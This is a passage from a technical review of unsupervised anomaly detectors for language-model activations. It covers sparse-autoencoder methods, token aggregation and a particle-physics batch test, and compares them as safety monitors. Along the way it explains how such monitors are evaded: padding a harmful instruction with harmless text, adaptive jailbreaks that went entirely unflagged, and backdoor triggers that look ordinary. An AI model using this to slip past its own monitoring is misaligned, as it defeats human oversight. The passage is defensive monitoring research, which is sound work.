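The method depends heavily on the kernel width. In 4,096 independent dimensions with unit variance, two normal activations are typically about 90 apart. A Gaussian kernel of width 10 gives such a pair a value of about $10^{-18}$, so $f(x)$ is essentially $-\rho$ for every new activation, normal or not. A very large width can smooth away the gaps between clusters. The width is hard to choose without anomalies to test on, and there may be no single width that suits a reference set whose clusters differ in density.

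### Reconstruction error

Reconstruction methods compress an activation $x$, reconstruct it, and measure the error. The simplest uses principal component analysis. It projects $x$ onto the $k$ directions of greatest variance in the reference set and takes the length of the remainder as the score. An autoencoder replaces the projection with a learned encoder $f$ and decoder $g$, and the score becomes $\lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert$. Both methods assume that a compression learned from normal data will reconstruct anomalies poorly.

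Reconstruction error misses any anomaly that lies within the directions the method keeps. In the two-dimensional example, suppose we keep only the long diagonal. The point $(10, 10)$ is far outside the normal range, but its reconstruction is perfect. Measuring distance only along the diagonal misses deviations perpendicular to it, as the table shows.

| Point | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis distance along the kept direction | Reconstruction error |
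|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.5, 1.5)$ | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| $(1.5, -1.5)$ | 2.1 | 6.7 | 0 | 2.1 |
| $(10, 10)$ | 14.1 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 0 |

An autoencoder with enough capacity can fail more broadly, because it may learn to copy nearly any input, including anomalies.

### Do more complicated detectors work better?

In *TEXT-ADBENCH*, Xiao and Fan (2025) compared seven simple detectors with three based on deep learning, on vectors that language models produced for whole texts. The simple group included every alternative described above except the Gaussian mixture and the autoencoder. The deep group included the autoencoder and Deep SVDD, a network trained to map normal data close to a central point. Xiao and Fan built twelve tasks from text classification datasets, treating some categories as normal and others as anomalous, and converted each text to a vector in 33 ways.

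The deep detectors did no better than simple ones such as nearest neighbours and isolation forests. A plausible reason is that a large language model has already largely arranged texts by meaning, which leaves little for a second network to learn. The choice of vectors mattered a great deal. On a task with spam text messages as the anomalies, the average AUROC across detectors was 0.40 with GloVe, an early set of word vectors, and 0.91 with the best vectors from a Llama 2 model.

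Good vectors did not help with every anomaly. In two tasks, positive film reviews were normal and negative ones anomalous, and the best set of vectors gave average AUROCs of only 0.56 and 0.72. Both kinds of review discuss the same films in similar words, and the detectors had no information marking sentiment as the difference that mattered. The benchmark covers topics, sentiment and spam, so its ranking may not hold for the harmful prompts that Chen and colleagues used to compare detectors in six language models.

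An even simpler detector, *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026), did well on other kinds of data. It records the range of each neuron's output on normal inputs, usually from the 1st to the 99th percentile. The anomaly score of a new input is the number of neurons whose outputs fall outside their ranges. This takes almost no extra time, because the network computes these outputs anyway.

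On 12 tabular datasets, RangeAD had an average AUROC of at least 0.79, and the best of the other methods, an autoencoder, had 0.76. In an image network with ordinary photographs as the reference set, its best version detected pictures of space with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.68 for the best competitor. The image comparison wasn't quite fair, since Hinkamp and colleagues trained two of the three competitors on only a tenth of the reference images to save memory. On the tabular data, RangeAD beat nearly all competitors even when the network was untrained. Its success may therefore come more from checking many combinations of the inputs than from what the network has learned.

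Hinkamp and colleagues mention language models only as future work. Counting out-of-range neurons would miss some anomalies there. With these percentiles, about 2% of neurons are out of range on a normal input. In the image network, where they monitored up to 17,664 neurons, that is up to about 350 neurons, and one extremely abnormal neuron would add only 1 to the count. RangeAD also ignores correlations, so it would give $(1.5, -1.5)$ a score of 0 because both coordinates are within their normal ranges.

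### Learning the density of activations

Normalizing flows and diffusion models can learn distributions of almost any shape. A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$ trained to turn normal activations into samples from a standard Gaussian. Because the network is invertible, it gives the density of the original activation exactly:

$$\log p(x) = \log \mathcal{N}(f(x);\, 0, I) + \log \left|\det J_f(x)\right| .$$

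Many flows split the vector into halves $x_a$ and $x_b$ to make the last term, the correction for changes in volume, easy to compute. A layer leaves $x_a$ unchanged and replaces $x_b$ with $x_b \cdot e^{s(x_a)} + t(x_a)$, where $s$ and $t$ are ordinary networks. We can undo this step exactly because $x_a$ is still available, and the logarithm of the volume change is the sum of the entries of $s(x_a)$. The next layer changes the other half.

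Training adjusts the network to make the reference activations as probable as possible, and the anomaly score is $-\log p(x)$. This score has the problems with density that Le Lan and Dinh describe, and they occur in practice. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2019 that a flow trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves. Flows have not shown a clear benefit on language models either. They only matched Mahalanobis distance in experiments with models fine-tuned to answer wrongly in certain contexts.

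Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained one on a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model reading web text. They call it the Generative Latent Prior. During training, they mix each activation $z_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon ,$$

for a random $t$ between 0 and 1. The network sees $z_t$ and $t$ and has to predict $\epsilon - z_0$, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate a new activation, it starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions backwards in small steps.

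The generated activations closely resembled real ones. Luo and colleagues measured the difference between the means and covariances of the two groups. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, activations from the largest version of the prior differed from real ones by 0.53, while two samples of real activations differed by 0.22. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Its reconstructions differed from real activations by 1.99, even though they were made from real activations.

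The prior was tested on steering and probing. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, but a large vector can make the text incoherent. Adding noise to the changed activation and then using the prior to remove it gave more fluent text for the same strength of effect. The probing tests looked for a single number inside a network that indicates whether a text involves some concept. Across 113 such tasks on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the best internal units of the prior had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for Llama's own neurons and 0.76 for the sparse autoencoder.

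Luo and colleagues suggest as a future direction that a high prediction error might indicate an unusual activation, as it does in some work on images, but they did not test anomaly detection. An operator could compute such a score by adding noise to an activation several times and averaging the squared error. The prior for the 8-billion-parameter model has 3.4 billion parameters, so scoring every token with ten noise samples would take roughly four times as much computation as running the language model. The prior also treats each token's activation separately, so it would miss an unusual sequence of individually normal activations.

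### From many tokens to one score

Each of these methods scores a single vector. The simplest ways to get one score per conversation are to score the last token's vector or the average of all the tokens' vectors.

Averaging activations across tokens hides short anomalies. Suppose 3 tokens out of 1,000 are shifted by 8 standard deviations along one direction. Each would be easy to detect if we measured that direction, but the average shifts by only 0.024 standard deviations. If the tokens vary independently, the average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.032, in the same units, so the anomaly moves it by less than one of its own standard deviations. In general, $m$ tokens shifted by $\delta$ in a text of $S$ tokens move the average by $m\delta/\sqrt{S}$ of its standard deviations. An attacker can therefore hide a short harmful instruction from a detector that averages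 activations by surrounding it with harmless text.

Taking the highest token score avoids the dilution but gives every token a chance to cause a false alarm. If 0.1% of normal tokens exceed the threshold, about 63% of normal 1,000-token conversations will contain at least one that does, again assuming independence. Keeping false alarms to 1% of these conversations requires a threshold that only one normal token in 100,000 exceeds.

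Averaging can also hide an anomaly that isn't short. In an example by Hofmann and colleagues, normal texts have two tokens, one near $(1, 1)$ and one near $(-1, -1)$. Anomalous texts have one token near $(-1, 1)$ and one near $(1, -1)$. Both kinds of text average to about $(0, 0)$, so no detector could distinguish them using only the average, even though the normal and anomalous tokens never overlap.

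The last token's vector has different weaknesses from the average vector, and neither is reliably better. In Xiao and Fan's benchmark, one set of Llama 3 vectors gave a mean AUROC of 0.90 on spam messages with the last token and 0.79 with the average. When the task was to separate one category of Wikipedia entry from others, the same model gave 0.75 with the last token and 0.95 with the average.

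AP-OOD, the method that Hofmann and colleagues propose, learns how to weight the tokens. They start from the fact that the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over directions,

$$D^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left(w_j^{T}\bar{z} - w_j^{T}\mu\right)^2 ,$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average token vector and the $w_j$ are suitably scaled directions. AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a different weighted average for each direction. The weight of token $z_s$ is proportional to $e^{\beta w_j^{T} z_s}$, so tokens that score highly along $w_j$ count for more. Training on normal texts chooses the directions that keep the distances small, with a penalty that prevents the $w_j$ from shrinking to zero. Setting $\beta = 0$ restores the plain average.

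Changing the weighting from $\beta = 0$ to $\beta = 0.25$ raised the average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.99 in a model that summarises BBC news articles, where the anomalies were texts from other news sources and from online conversations. Hofmann and colleagues then tried Pythia-160M, a small language model. The reference set came from its training data, a broad collection of texts called the Pile, and the anomalies came from five other sources.

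| Method | Mean AUROC | Reported FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| AP-OOD | 0.867 | 55.8% |
| Perplexity | 0.776 | 59.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance of the average | 0.678 | 76.1% |

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the text, and it needs no access to activations. FPR95 stands for the false positive rate at 95% true positives. Hofmann and colleagues describe setting the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the reported figure appears to be the share of anomalies that also pass. On this reading, AP-OOD caught about 44% of anomalies and Mahalanobis distance caught about 24%. If "positives" instead means anomalies, catching 95% of them with AP-OOD would require flagging 56% of normal texts. Neither result would be good enough for routine monitoring.

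Results for individual sources also varied widely around the average. Measured by FPR95, AP-OOD missed 1.5% of Twitter posts but 88% of posts from the forum 4chan, even though its AUROC on the 4chan posts was 0.88. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.35 on 4chan, so it usually rated these posts as more normal than the reference texts. Hofmann and colleagues also used some outliers to choose settings such as $\beta$, even in the experiments they call unsupervised, so an operator without outliers might get worse results.

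### Combining layers without labels

The choice of layer raises a similar problem. Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, scored texts at every layer of several text classifiers. The best layer varied with the kind of anomaly, and the last layer, which most earlier work used, was rarely the best.

Picking the best layer requires anomalies to test on, so Darrin and colleagues combine the layers instead. They compute an anomaly score at each layer, so a 12-layer network gives a list of 12 scores for each text. They do the same for the reference texts and then apply a second detector, such as an isolation forest or the local outlier factor, to the lists. A text can stand out because its score is high at one layer or because its scores follow an unusual pattern across layers. On more than 186 pairs of normal and anomalous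 datasets, they report results comparable to those of the best single layer chosen using labels. They scored texts separately against each of their classifiers' known classes, so a chatbot would need a version without that step.

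## Scoring activations by their sparse features

Most of the scores described so far use an activation's original coordinates, where thousands of irrelevant directions can hide an anomaly. Chen and colleagues represent each activation as a short list of active features, then compare it with similar safe activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis. This is the idea that a language model encodes each concept as a direction in activation space, so that an activation is roughly a sum of the few directions relevant to the input. A model can have many more concepts than coordinates if the directions are nearly perpendicular. Each coordinate then mixes many concepts, and a sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them again. It has an encoder and a decoder:

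$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\, a + b_E), \qquad \hat a = W_D\, z + b_D .$$

For Llama 3 8B, the activation $a$ has 4,096 numbers and the feature vector $z$ has 16,384. The function ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A feature is active if its value is above zero, and the value is its strength. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per active feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Training minimises

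$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j ,$$

averaged over the training data. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second penalises feature strength, which drives most features to exactly zero.

Typically, about 100 features remain active. The average was 66 for Llama 3 8B and ranged from 48 to 227 for three other models. Chen and colleagues trained each autoencoder on about 206,000 activations from safe text, which took under five minutes on one graphics card.

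### Local sparsity

Chen and colleagues assume that similar inputs share most of their active features, and call this local sparsity. They credit the observation to *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025), which studied small neighbourhoods of similar training examples, such as the 50 nearest neighbours of an image.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the set of features active on input $x$, and let $N(x)$ be the safe inputs within some distance of it. Local sparsity means that

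$$s_{\text{loc}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\bigcup_{x' \in N(x)} \phi(x')\Big|$$

is much smaller than the total number of features. If 50 neighbours each had 100 active features and shared none of them, the union would contain 5,000. If they shared most of them, it might contain a few hundred, and a detector for that neighbourhood could ignore all the others.

### FreqMask-KM step by step

FreqMask-KM is the simpler of Chen and colleagues' two detectors. Its input is the activation at the last token of the model's response, so an operator can use it to withhold a finished response but not to stop the model from starting one. Setting it up and using it takes five steps.

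1. Encode every safe activation with the sparse autoencoder.
2. Sort the resulting feature vectors into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each vector to its nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the mean of its vectors.
3. Count how often each feature is active across all the safe data, and keep only the most frequent ones. This list of 25 to 400 features, the mask, is the same for every cluster.
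4. Encode a new activation, find the nearest cluster centre $\mu_c$ using all features, and add up the differences from that centre over the kept features $M$:

$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in M} |z_j - \mu_{c,j}| .$$

5. Flag the response if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the mask keeps three features, whose averages in the nearest cluster are 2, 0.5 and 1. A new activation with strengths 2.5, 0 and 4 scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 4, mostly because the third feature is unusually strong. A strong fourth feature that never activates on safe text can affect the choice of cluster, but it adds nothing to the score because the mask keeps only features that are common in safe text.

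For each cluster, the second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a mask and trains a small adjustment to the autoencoder so that the masked features reconstruct the cluster's safe activations well. Its anomaly score is the reconstruction error. The adjustment raised AUROC on four models but lowered it on two, where Chen and colleagues turned it off.

### Results on six models

Chen and colleagues tested both detectors on six open models. For each model, they used about 206,000 safe examples, including mathematics problems, programming tasks, general instructions and the harmless parts of the test benchmarks. They fitted the detectors to 80% of these and held out the rest. They also used about 314,000 unsafe examples per model, in three categories: requests for harmful content, toxic language about groups of people, and jailbreaks produced by eight attack methods.

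The table gives AUROC and then recall at a 5% false-alarm rate, both averaged over the three categories.

| Model | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 / 68% | 0.896 / 69% | 0.892 / 46% | 0.881 / 66% | 0.993 / 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 / 46% | 0.912 / 45% | 0.913 / 41% | 0.906 / 38% | 0.972 / 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 / 43% | 0.917 / 58% | 0.914 / 46% | 0.942 / 64% | 0.993 / 96% |
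| gpt-oss-20b | 0.900 / 54% | 0.919 / 72% | 0.843 / 42% | 0.925 / 73% | 0.990 / 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 / 26% | 0.904 / 64% | 0.901 / 64% | 0.861 / 62% | 0.983 / 94% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 / 29% | 0.794 / 36% | 0.756 / 26% | 0.780 / 34% | 0.982 / 88% |

On the five larger models, the best unsupervised AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for the probe. The gap in recall was much wider. The best unsupervised method for each model missed between 27% and 54% of unsafe responses, while the probe missed at most 9%. No unsupervised method was best on every model. A one-class support vector machine had the highest unsupervised recall on Ministral (69.4%) but the lowest recall of the main methods on Llama 3.

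The advantage over older methods is small. Averaged over the five larger models, AUROC was 0.904 for FreqMask-KM and 0.909 for LearnedMask-LoRA, compared with 0.903 for the Gaussian mixture and 0.893 for Mahalanobis distance, neither of which uses a sparse autoencoder.

Chen and colleagues also chose every method's settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. FreqMask-KM's performance depends heavily on these settings. On Ministral, its AUROC was 0.914 with 50 clusters but about 0.77 with 25 or 100. On Qwen3, with 100 clusters, it was 0.915 with a mask of 200 features but 0.38 with a mask of 50. An operator without unsafe examples could easily choose a bad setting without knowing it.

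Detecting an attacker who keeps trying different inputs is harder than detecting the unsafe inputs in a fixed benchmark. Chen and colleagues ran a jailbreak attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request until the model complies. It succeeded on 49 of 50 requests to Llama 3 8B, and FreqMask-KM flagged none of them, even though the attack tried only to prevent refusals, not to lower the anomaly score. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that their method detects new unsafe inputs that were not adapted to the defence.

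### How much does locality matter?

Chen and colleagues tested whether safe clusters are low-dimensional by counting the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance. This definition of effective dimension differs from the one based on squared variances, but it also measures how many directions matter. They calculated it for all features, for the features in FreqMask-KM's mask, and for each cluster using the features most often active in it.

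| Model | All 16,384 features | Shared mask | Separate masks, median cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 51 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43 | 41 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78 | 18 | 17.5 |

The cluster medians were 36 dimensions for Qwen2 1.5B and 40.5 for Ministral. The whole feature space has only 43 to 78 dimensions, so much of the reduction happens before any clustering. On gpt-oss-20b, the separate masks give almost no further reduction.

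Lower dimension did not always improve detection either. Chen and colleagues tested a more local version of FreqMask-KM, which gives each cluster its own list of frequent features. Its average AUROC on the five larger models was 0.790, compared with 0.904 for the shared list. This may be because the most common features in a cluster are not always the ones that unsafe inputs change.

Removing the mask entirely lowered AUROC by 0.119 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.090 on Gemma, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four models. Chen and colleagues conclude that any successful detector must use local sparsity, whether by design or implicitly. Their results are compatible with this, but plain Mahalanobis distance succeeds with no local component, so it is hard to see what would count against the claim.

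### New harmless inputs

The harmless test examples in the main experiment came from the same sources as the reference set. Chen and colleagues then added harmless examples from two sources absent from the reference set: HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, and a collection of ordinary requests for help. FreqMask-KM's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, so the detector usually rated a harmless example as more anomalous than an unsafe one. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless examples from familiar sources, it flagged 12% to 92% of those from the new sources. Feng and colleagues found the same kind of failure with harmless conversations in Swahili.

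The clusters suggested a remedy. On every model, between two and nine clusters contained half of the unsafe examples, and between one and three different clusters contained half of the new harmless ones. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the score $s(x)$ with

$$g(x) = a_c\, s(x) + b_c ,$$

where $a_c$ and $b_c$ depend on the cluster. They fitted these numbers by logistic regression to a labelled sample containing 1% of the unsafe examples, 1% of the new harmless examples and half of the familiar safe ones. Clusters with few labelled examples stay close to a single pair of values fitted to all clusters together. Rescaling every score in the same way would not help, because it would leave their order unchanged.

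After this calibration, both detectors had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.99, and FreqMask-KM flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless examples. In this comparison, LearnedMask-LoRA beat the supervised probe on all six models. About ten labelled examples of each kind were enough to raise FreqMask-KM's AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.89.

In the terminology of Ruff and colleagues, the calibrated detector is semi-supervised rather than unsupervised. Chen and colleagues fit the autoencoder, clusters and mask without unsafe examples, but a classifier trained on labels makes the final decision from the anomaly score and the cluster. Even one percent of the unsafe set is about 3,100 examples.

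The calibration examples come from the same two harmless sources and three unsafe categories as the test examples. The improvement therefore shows only that a few labels can correct for a change the operator has already noticed. The test doesn't cover a third harmless source or a new kind of attack. If a new attack produced activations in a cluster calibration had marked as harmless, the correction would make the attack harder to detect. Chen and colleagues argue that a small labelled sample is realistic and advise against using unsupervised detectors alone.

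### What the theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues also prove that FreqMask-KM can learn from a reasonable amount of safe data despite the large number of features. Their theorem compares the fitted detector $\hat f$ with an ideal version $f^*$ that knows the exact distribution of safe inputs. Both use the same threshold. If $P_0$ is the distribution of safe inputs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

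$$P_0(\hat f \ne f^*) \le \eta + L\left[\rho + \sqrt{\frac{2s}{n\pi}}\left(v + B\sqrt{2\log\frac{4K}{\delta}}\right)\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of safe examples, $K$ is the number of clusters, $\pi$ is the share of the data in the smallest cluster, and $s$ is the largest number of kept features that vary within any cluster. The constants $v$ and $B$ limit how spread out a cluster is, and $L$ limits how many safe scores can lie close to the threshold. The square-root term is the error from estimating cluster centres with limited data. It depends on $s$ rather than on all 16,384 features, and it halves when $n$ quadruples.

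The theorem also requires enough data to identify the most frequent features:

$$n \ge \frac{8}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{4d}{\delta},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\gamma$ is the difference in frequency between the last feature in the mask and the next one. Doubling $d$ from 16,384 raises this requirement by only 5% at $\delta = 0.05$. But a small $\gamma$ is expensive. A difference of 5 percentage points requires about 45,000 examples, and a difference of 1 point requires about 1.1 million, far more than the roughly 165,000 used for fitting. With so many features ranked by frequency, neighbouring ones may well differ by less than a point.

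The other two terms, $\eta$ and $\rho$, measure the errors caused by imperfect clustering. They remain in the bound, and the theorem does not show that they become small. The theorem also assumes that the autoencoder is fixed in advance or trained on separate data, but in the experiments, the autoencoder and the detector were trained on the same pool of safe activations.

Most importantly, the theorem concerns only safe inputs. It can show that the fitted detector closely matches the ideal one, but the ideal detector might still miss most unsafe inputs. Chen and colleagues say that local sparsity does not determine whether safe and unsafe inputs are separable. They construct an example in which one frequent feature separates the two perfectly, but a growing number of weak, random features obscure it unless a mask removes them. A mask that removed the useful feature instead would make the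 two harder to separate.

### Features missing from the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions that depends on its training data. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that the dictionary will have no feature for a backdoor unless the training data include a sizeable share of activations with the backdoor's trigger. This objection seems especially serious for Chen and colleagues, who train their autoencoders only on safe data.

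Zhong and Raghunathan also cite the AxBench benchmark, in which features from sparse autoencoders had an F1 score of 0.702 at detecting concepts when half of the examples were positive, but 0.239 when 1% were. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, so it falls when positives become rare even if the detector stays the same. With the same change in the share of positives, the F1 score of a detector with 70% recall and a 30% false-alarm rate would drop from 0.70 to about 0.04. The decline in AxBench is therefore weak evidence that features were missing.

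A detector may not need a special feature for each threat. Chen and colleagues compared the features active in more than half of a cluster's safe examples with those active in more than half of its unsafe ones. The median overlap was at least 94% on every model, so the score mostly reflected how strongly ordinary features were active. However, the comparison covered only the features in the mask, which are common in safe text by construction, so it could have missed rare features that unsafe inputs activate.

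Work on images suggests that the pattern of active features can matter too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that normal and unusual images activate distinct sets of features. Its score compares an image's features with the average for the image's predicted class, using a similarity measure that ignores overall strength. In one image classifier, the score detected unfamiliar kinds of image with an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best competing method. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) also reports consistent patterns of active features within each class of normal images. These classes come from labelled training images, which may make the patterns clearer than they would be in clusters of chatbot responses.

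An input that the dictionary describes badly may also reveal itself through a large reconstruction error or an unusually large number of active features. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the two in what they call an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2}{m} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i},$$

where $m$ is the median squared reconstruction error on the training data and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ is active. A feature active on half of the examples has a weight of 0, and one active on 1% has a weight of 4.6. This is nearly the opposite of FreqMask-KM, which discards rare features.

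Suresh and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model and sparse autoencoders trained only on children's stories without spelling mistakes, so the autoencoders had no chance to learn a feature for typos. When they put a typo in every word, the number of active features rose by nearly 30% in one layer. With typos in half of the words, the average energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text.

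This partly answers the objection, since an anomaly can be detectable without having its own feature. But typos are harmless, so a detector based on the energy score would have the same trouble as FreqMask-KM with new harmless inputs. Suresh and colleagues also found more active features in successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B than in unsuccessful ones. The autoencoder they used was trained on data from a million real chatbot conversations, which may have included jailbreaks. A backdoor trigger could evade both FreqMask-KM and the energy score if a few common features at ordinary strengths reconstructed the activation it produced well.

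## Comparing a batch with a reference: the test from particle physics

A backdoor trigger whose activations look ordinary individually may still be detectable if many triggered prompts arrive together, because they increase the number of activations in one part of the space. Particle physicists look for the same kind of excess when they search for new particles. The Standard Model, the current theory of known particles, predicts how often a collider should record each kind of collision, or event.

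In *Learning New Physics from a Machine*, D'Agnolo and Wulzer (2018) explain why the excess is likely to be small. Earlier experiments have ruled out large and obvious departures from the theory, so any that remain must either affect a rare kind of event or change a common kind only slightly. Physicists usually design a test for a particular hypothetical particle, but a test designed for a narrow peak at one mass will miss a particle with a different mass. D'Agnolo and Wulzer wanted a test that would learn from the data where the excess is.

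### Counting points in a region

Suppose we expect 10,000 normal activations in a batch, and the batch also contains 100 anomalies, all in a region that holds 1% of normal activations. We expect 100 normal activations there, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100}=10$, so finding about 200 is an excess of 10 standard deviations. But any single activation from the region is as likely to be normal as anomalous, and before seeing the batch we had no reason to suspect this region more than any other of the same size.

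If the anomalies are spread over a region that holds half of all normal activations, the excess is still 100, but the expected count is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 71. The excess is now 1.4 standard deviations, and chance produces an excess at least that large about 8% of the time.

In general, if $N$ is the expected number of normal activations, $\varepsilon N$ the number of anomalies and $q$ the region's share of normal activations, the excess in standard deviations is

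$$\frac{\varepsilon N}{\sqrt{qN}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{N}{q}} .$$

The excess, measured in standard deviations, grows slowly with batch size. With the same proportion of anomalies, a batch would need 500,000 activations for the excess in the large region to reach 10 standard deviations.

These figures are for a batch whose size varies by chance, as it does in a collider. If an operator fixes the batch at 10,000, the anomalies take the place of normal activations, and the excess in the large region drops to 1 standard deviation. The calculation also assumes that we know which region to check. Searching many regions makes it more likely that one has a large excess by chance, which physicists call the look-elsewhere effect.

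### The New Physics Learning Machine

D'Agnolo and Wulzer's method, later named the New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM), learns the region and tests the excess in one step. Let $n(x|R)$ be the density of normal points multiplied by $N_0$, the number we expect in a normal batch. The method describes any alternative as a distortion of this density:

$$n_f(x) = n(x|R)\, e^{f(x)} .$$

Where $f$ is 0, the alternative predicts the normal number of points. Where $f$ is $\log 2$, it predicts twice as many.

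The next step is to calculate how probable the inspected batch $D$ is under each alternative. The number of points is informative as well as their positions, so D'Agnolo and Wulzer use the extended likelihood, which includes the Poisson probability of the total count. For a batch of $N_D$ points it is

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \frac{e^{-N_f}}{N_D!}\prod_{x\in D} n_f(x), \qquad N_f = \int n_f(x)\,dx .$$

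Dividing by the likelihood of the reference, where $f=0$, cancels the factorial and every factor $n(x|R)$. The logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log\frac{\mathcal{L}(f)}{\mathcal{L}(0)} = N_0 - N_f + \sum_{x\in D} f(x) .$$

This no longer requires a formula for the normal density at each point, only the difference $N_f - N_0$, which is the integral of $n(x|R)(e^{f(x)}-1)$. We can estimate that integral from a reference set $\mathcal{R}$ of $N_{\mathcal{R}}$ points. Reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

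$$L[f] = \frac{N_0}{N_{\mathcal{R}}}\sum_{x\in \mathcal{R}}\left(e^{f(x)}-1\right) - \sum_{x\in D} f(x) .$$

The loss falls when $f$ is high at inspected points and rises when $f$ is high at reference points. The test statistic is twice the largest log-likelihood ratio, or

$$t = -2\min_f L[f] .$$

We can check this on a single bin where we expect 100 points and observe 130. With a constant $f$, the loss is $100(e^f-1)-130f$. It is lowest when $100e^f=130$, so $f=\log 1.3\approx 0.262$. The minimum loss is $30-34.1=-4.1$, and $t$ is about 8.2. With one free parameter, $\sqrt{t}$ is roughly the size of the discrepancy in standard deviations. Here it is 2.9, close to the 3 we get by dividing the excess of 30 by $\sqrt{100}$.

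A more flexible $f$ can make $t$ large even for a clean batch, because the fit always finds some chance pattern. Physicists therefore repeat the whole fit on calibration replicas and calculate a p-value from the share of replicas with a $t$ at least as large as the one observed.

The fitted $f$ also shows where the batch differs from the reference. In a region where $e^f$ is 2, about half of the batch's activations are surplus relative to the reference.

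### How flexible the fit should be

The simplest flexible $f$ is a histogram with a separate constant in each bin. D'Agnolo and Wulzer point out that noise from the bins without anomalies then hides the anomalous ones. Each bin without an anomaly adds about 1 to $t$ by chance, with a variance of about 2. The total from 1,000 such bins has a standard deviation of about 45, so an extra 8 from one unusual bin would go unnoticed. The number of bins also grows quickly with dimension. Dividing each of five coordinates into ten intervals gives 100,000 bins.

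D'Agnolo and Wulzer use a small neural network for $f$ instead. It varies smoothly and can represent an arbitrarily sharp peak with only three neurons. They must limit the size of its weights, because otherwise $f$ could grow without bound at the inspected points while staying near zero at the reference points, and the loss would have no minimum.

The test can miss a real difference when the alternatives are either too inflexible or too flexible. In a small example from *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing*, Grosso, Letizia and colleagues (2023) drew 50 numbers from an equal mixture of two Gaussians and tested them against a standard Gaussian. When the alternatives were single Gaussians, the best fit was almost the same as the reference, and the p-value was 0.68. With two Gaussians, the p-value fell to 0.05. With fifteen, the alternative could fit the chance fluctuations in any 50 numbers,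 so clean batches gave equally large values of $t$ and the test failed.

### A faster version with kernels

The neural network takes hours to train, and every calibration replica requires another training run. Letizia, Losapio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning new physics efficiently with nonparametric methods*, replaced it with a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-c_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

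The centres $c_i$ are a random sample of the points in the inspected batch and the reference set. Training changes only the weights $w_i$, which may be positive or negative, so $f$ can represent shortages as well as excesses. Using every point as a centre would take time proportional to the cube of the number of points. Falkon, the solver that Letizia and colleagues use, keeps only $M$ centres and finds an approximate solution much faster.

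They also changed the loss. Their version trains a classifier to distinguish the two sets by minimising

$$\frac{N_0}{N_{\mathcal{R}}}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{R}}\log\left(1+e^{f(x)}\right)+\sum_{x\in D}\log\left(1+e^{-f(x)}\right)$$

plus a penalty on large weights. With unlimited data and no penalty, the best $f$ is again the logarithm of the density ratio. In the one-bin example, this loss also gives $f=\log 1.3$. It can't fall below zero, which makes training more stable. But its minimum is no longer directly related to $t$, so Letizia and colleagues insert the fitted $f$ into the original formula for $t$. With limited data, this may not give the largest possible likelihood ratio.

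They choose all the settings from reference data, without using any example of a signal:

- The number of centres is at least the square root of the total number of points.
- The kernel width $\sigma$ is the 90th percentile of the distances between pairs of reference points.
- The strength $\lambda$ of the penalty is as small as possible without making the training unstable.

Letizia and colleagues compared the two versions on three kinds of simulated collision.

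| Simulated data | Coordinates | Kernel training time | Network training time | Sensitivity of the kernel version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of muons | 5 | 45 seconds | 4.2 hours | Slightly lower |
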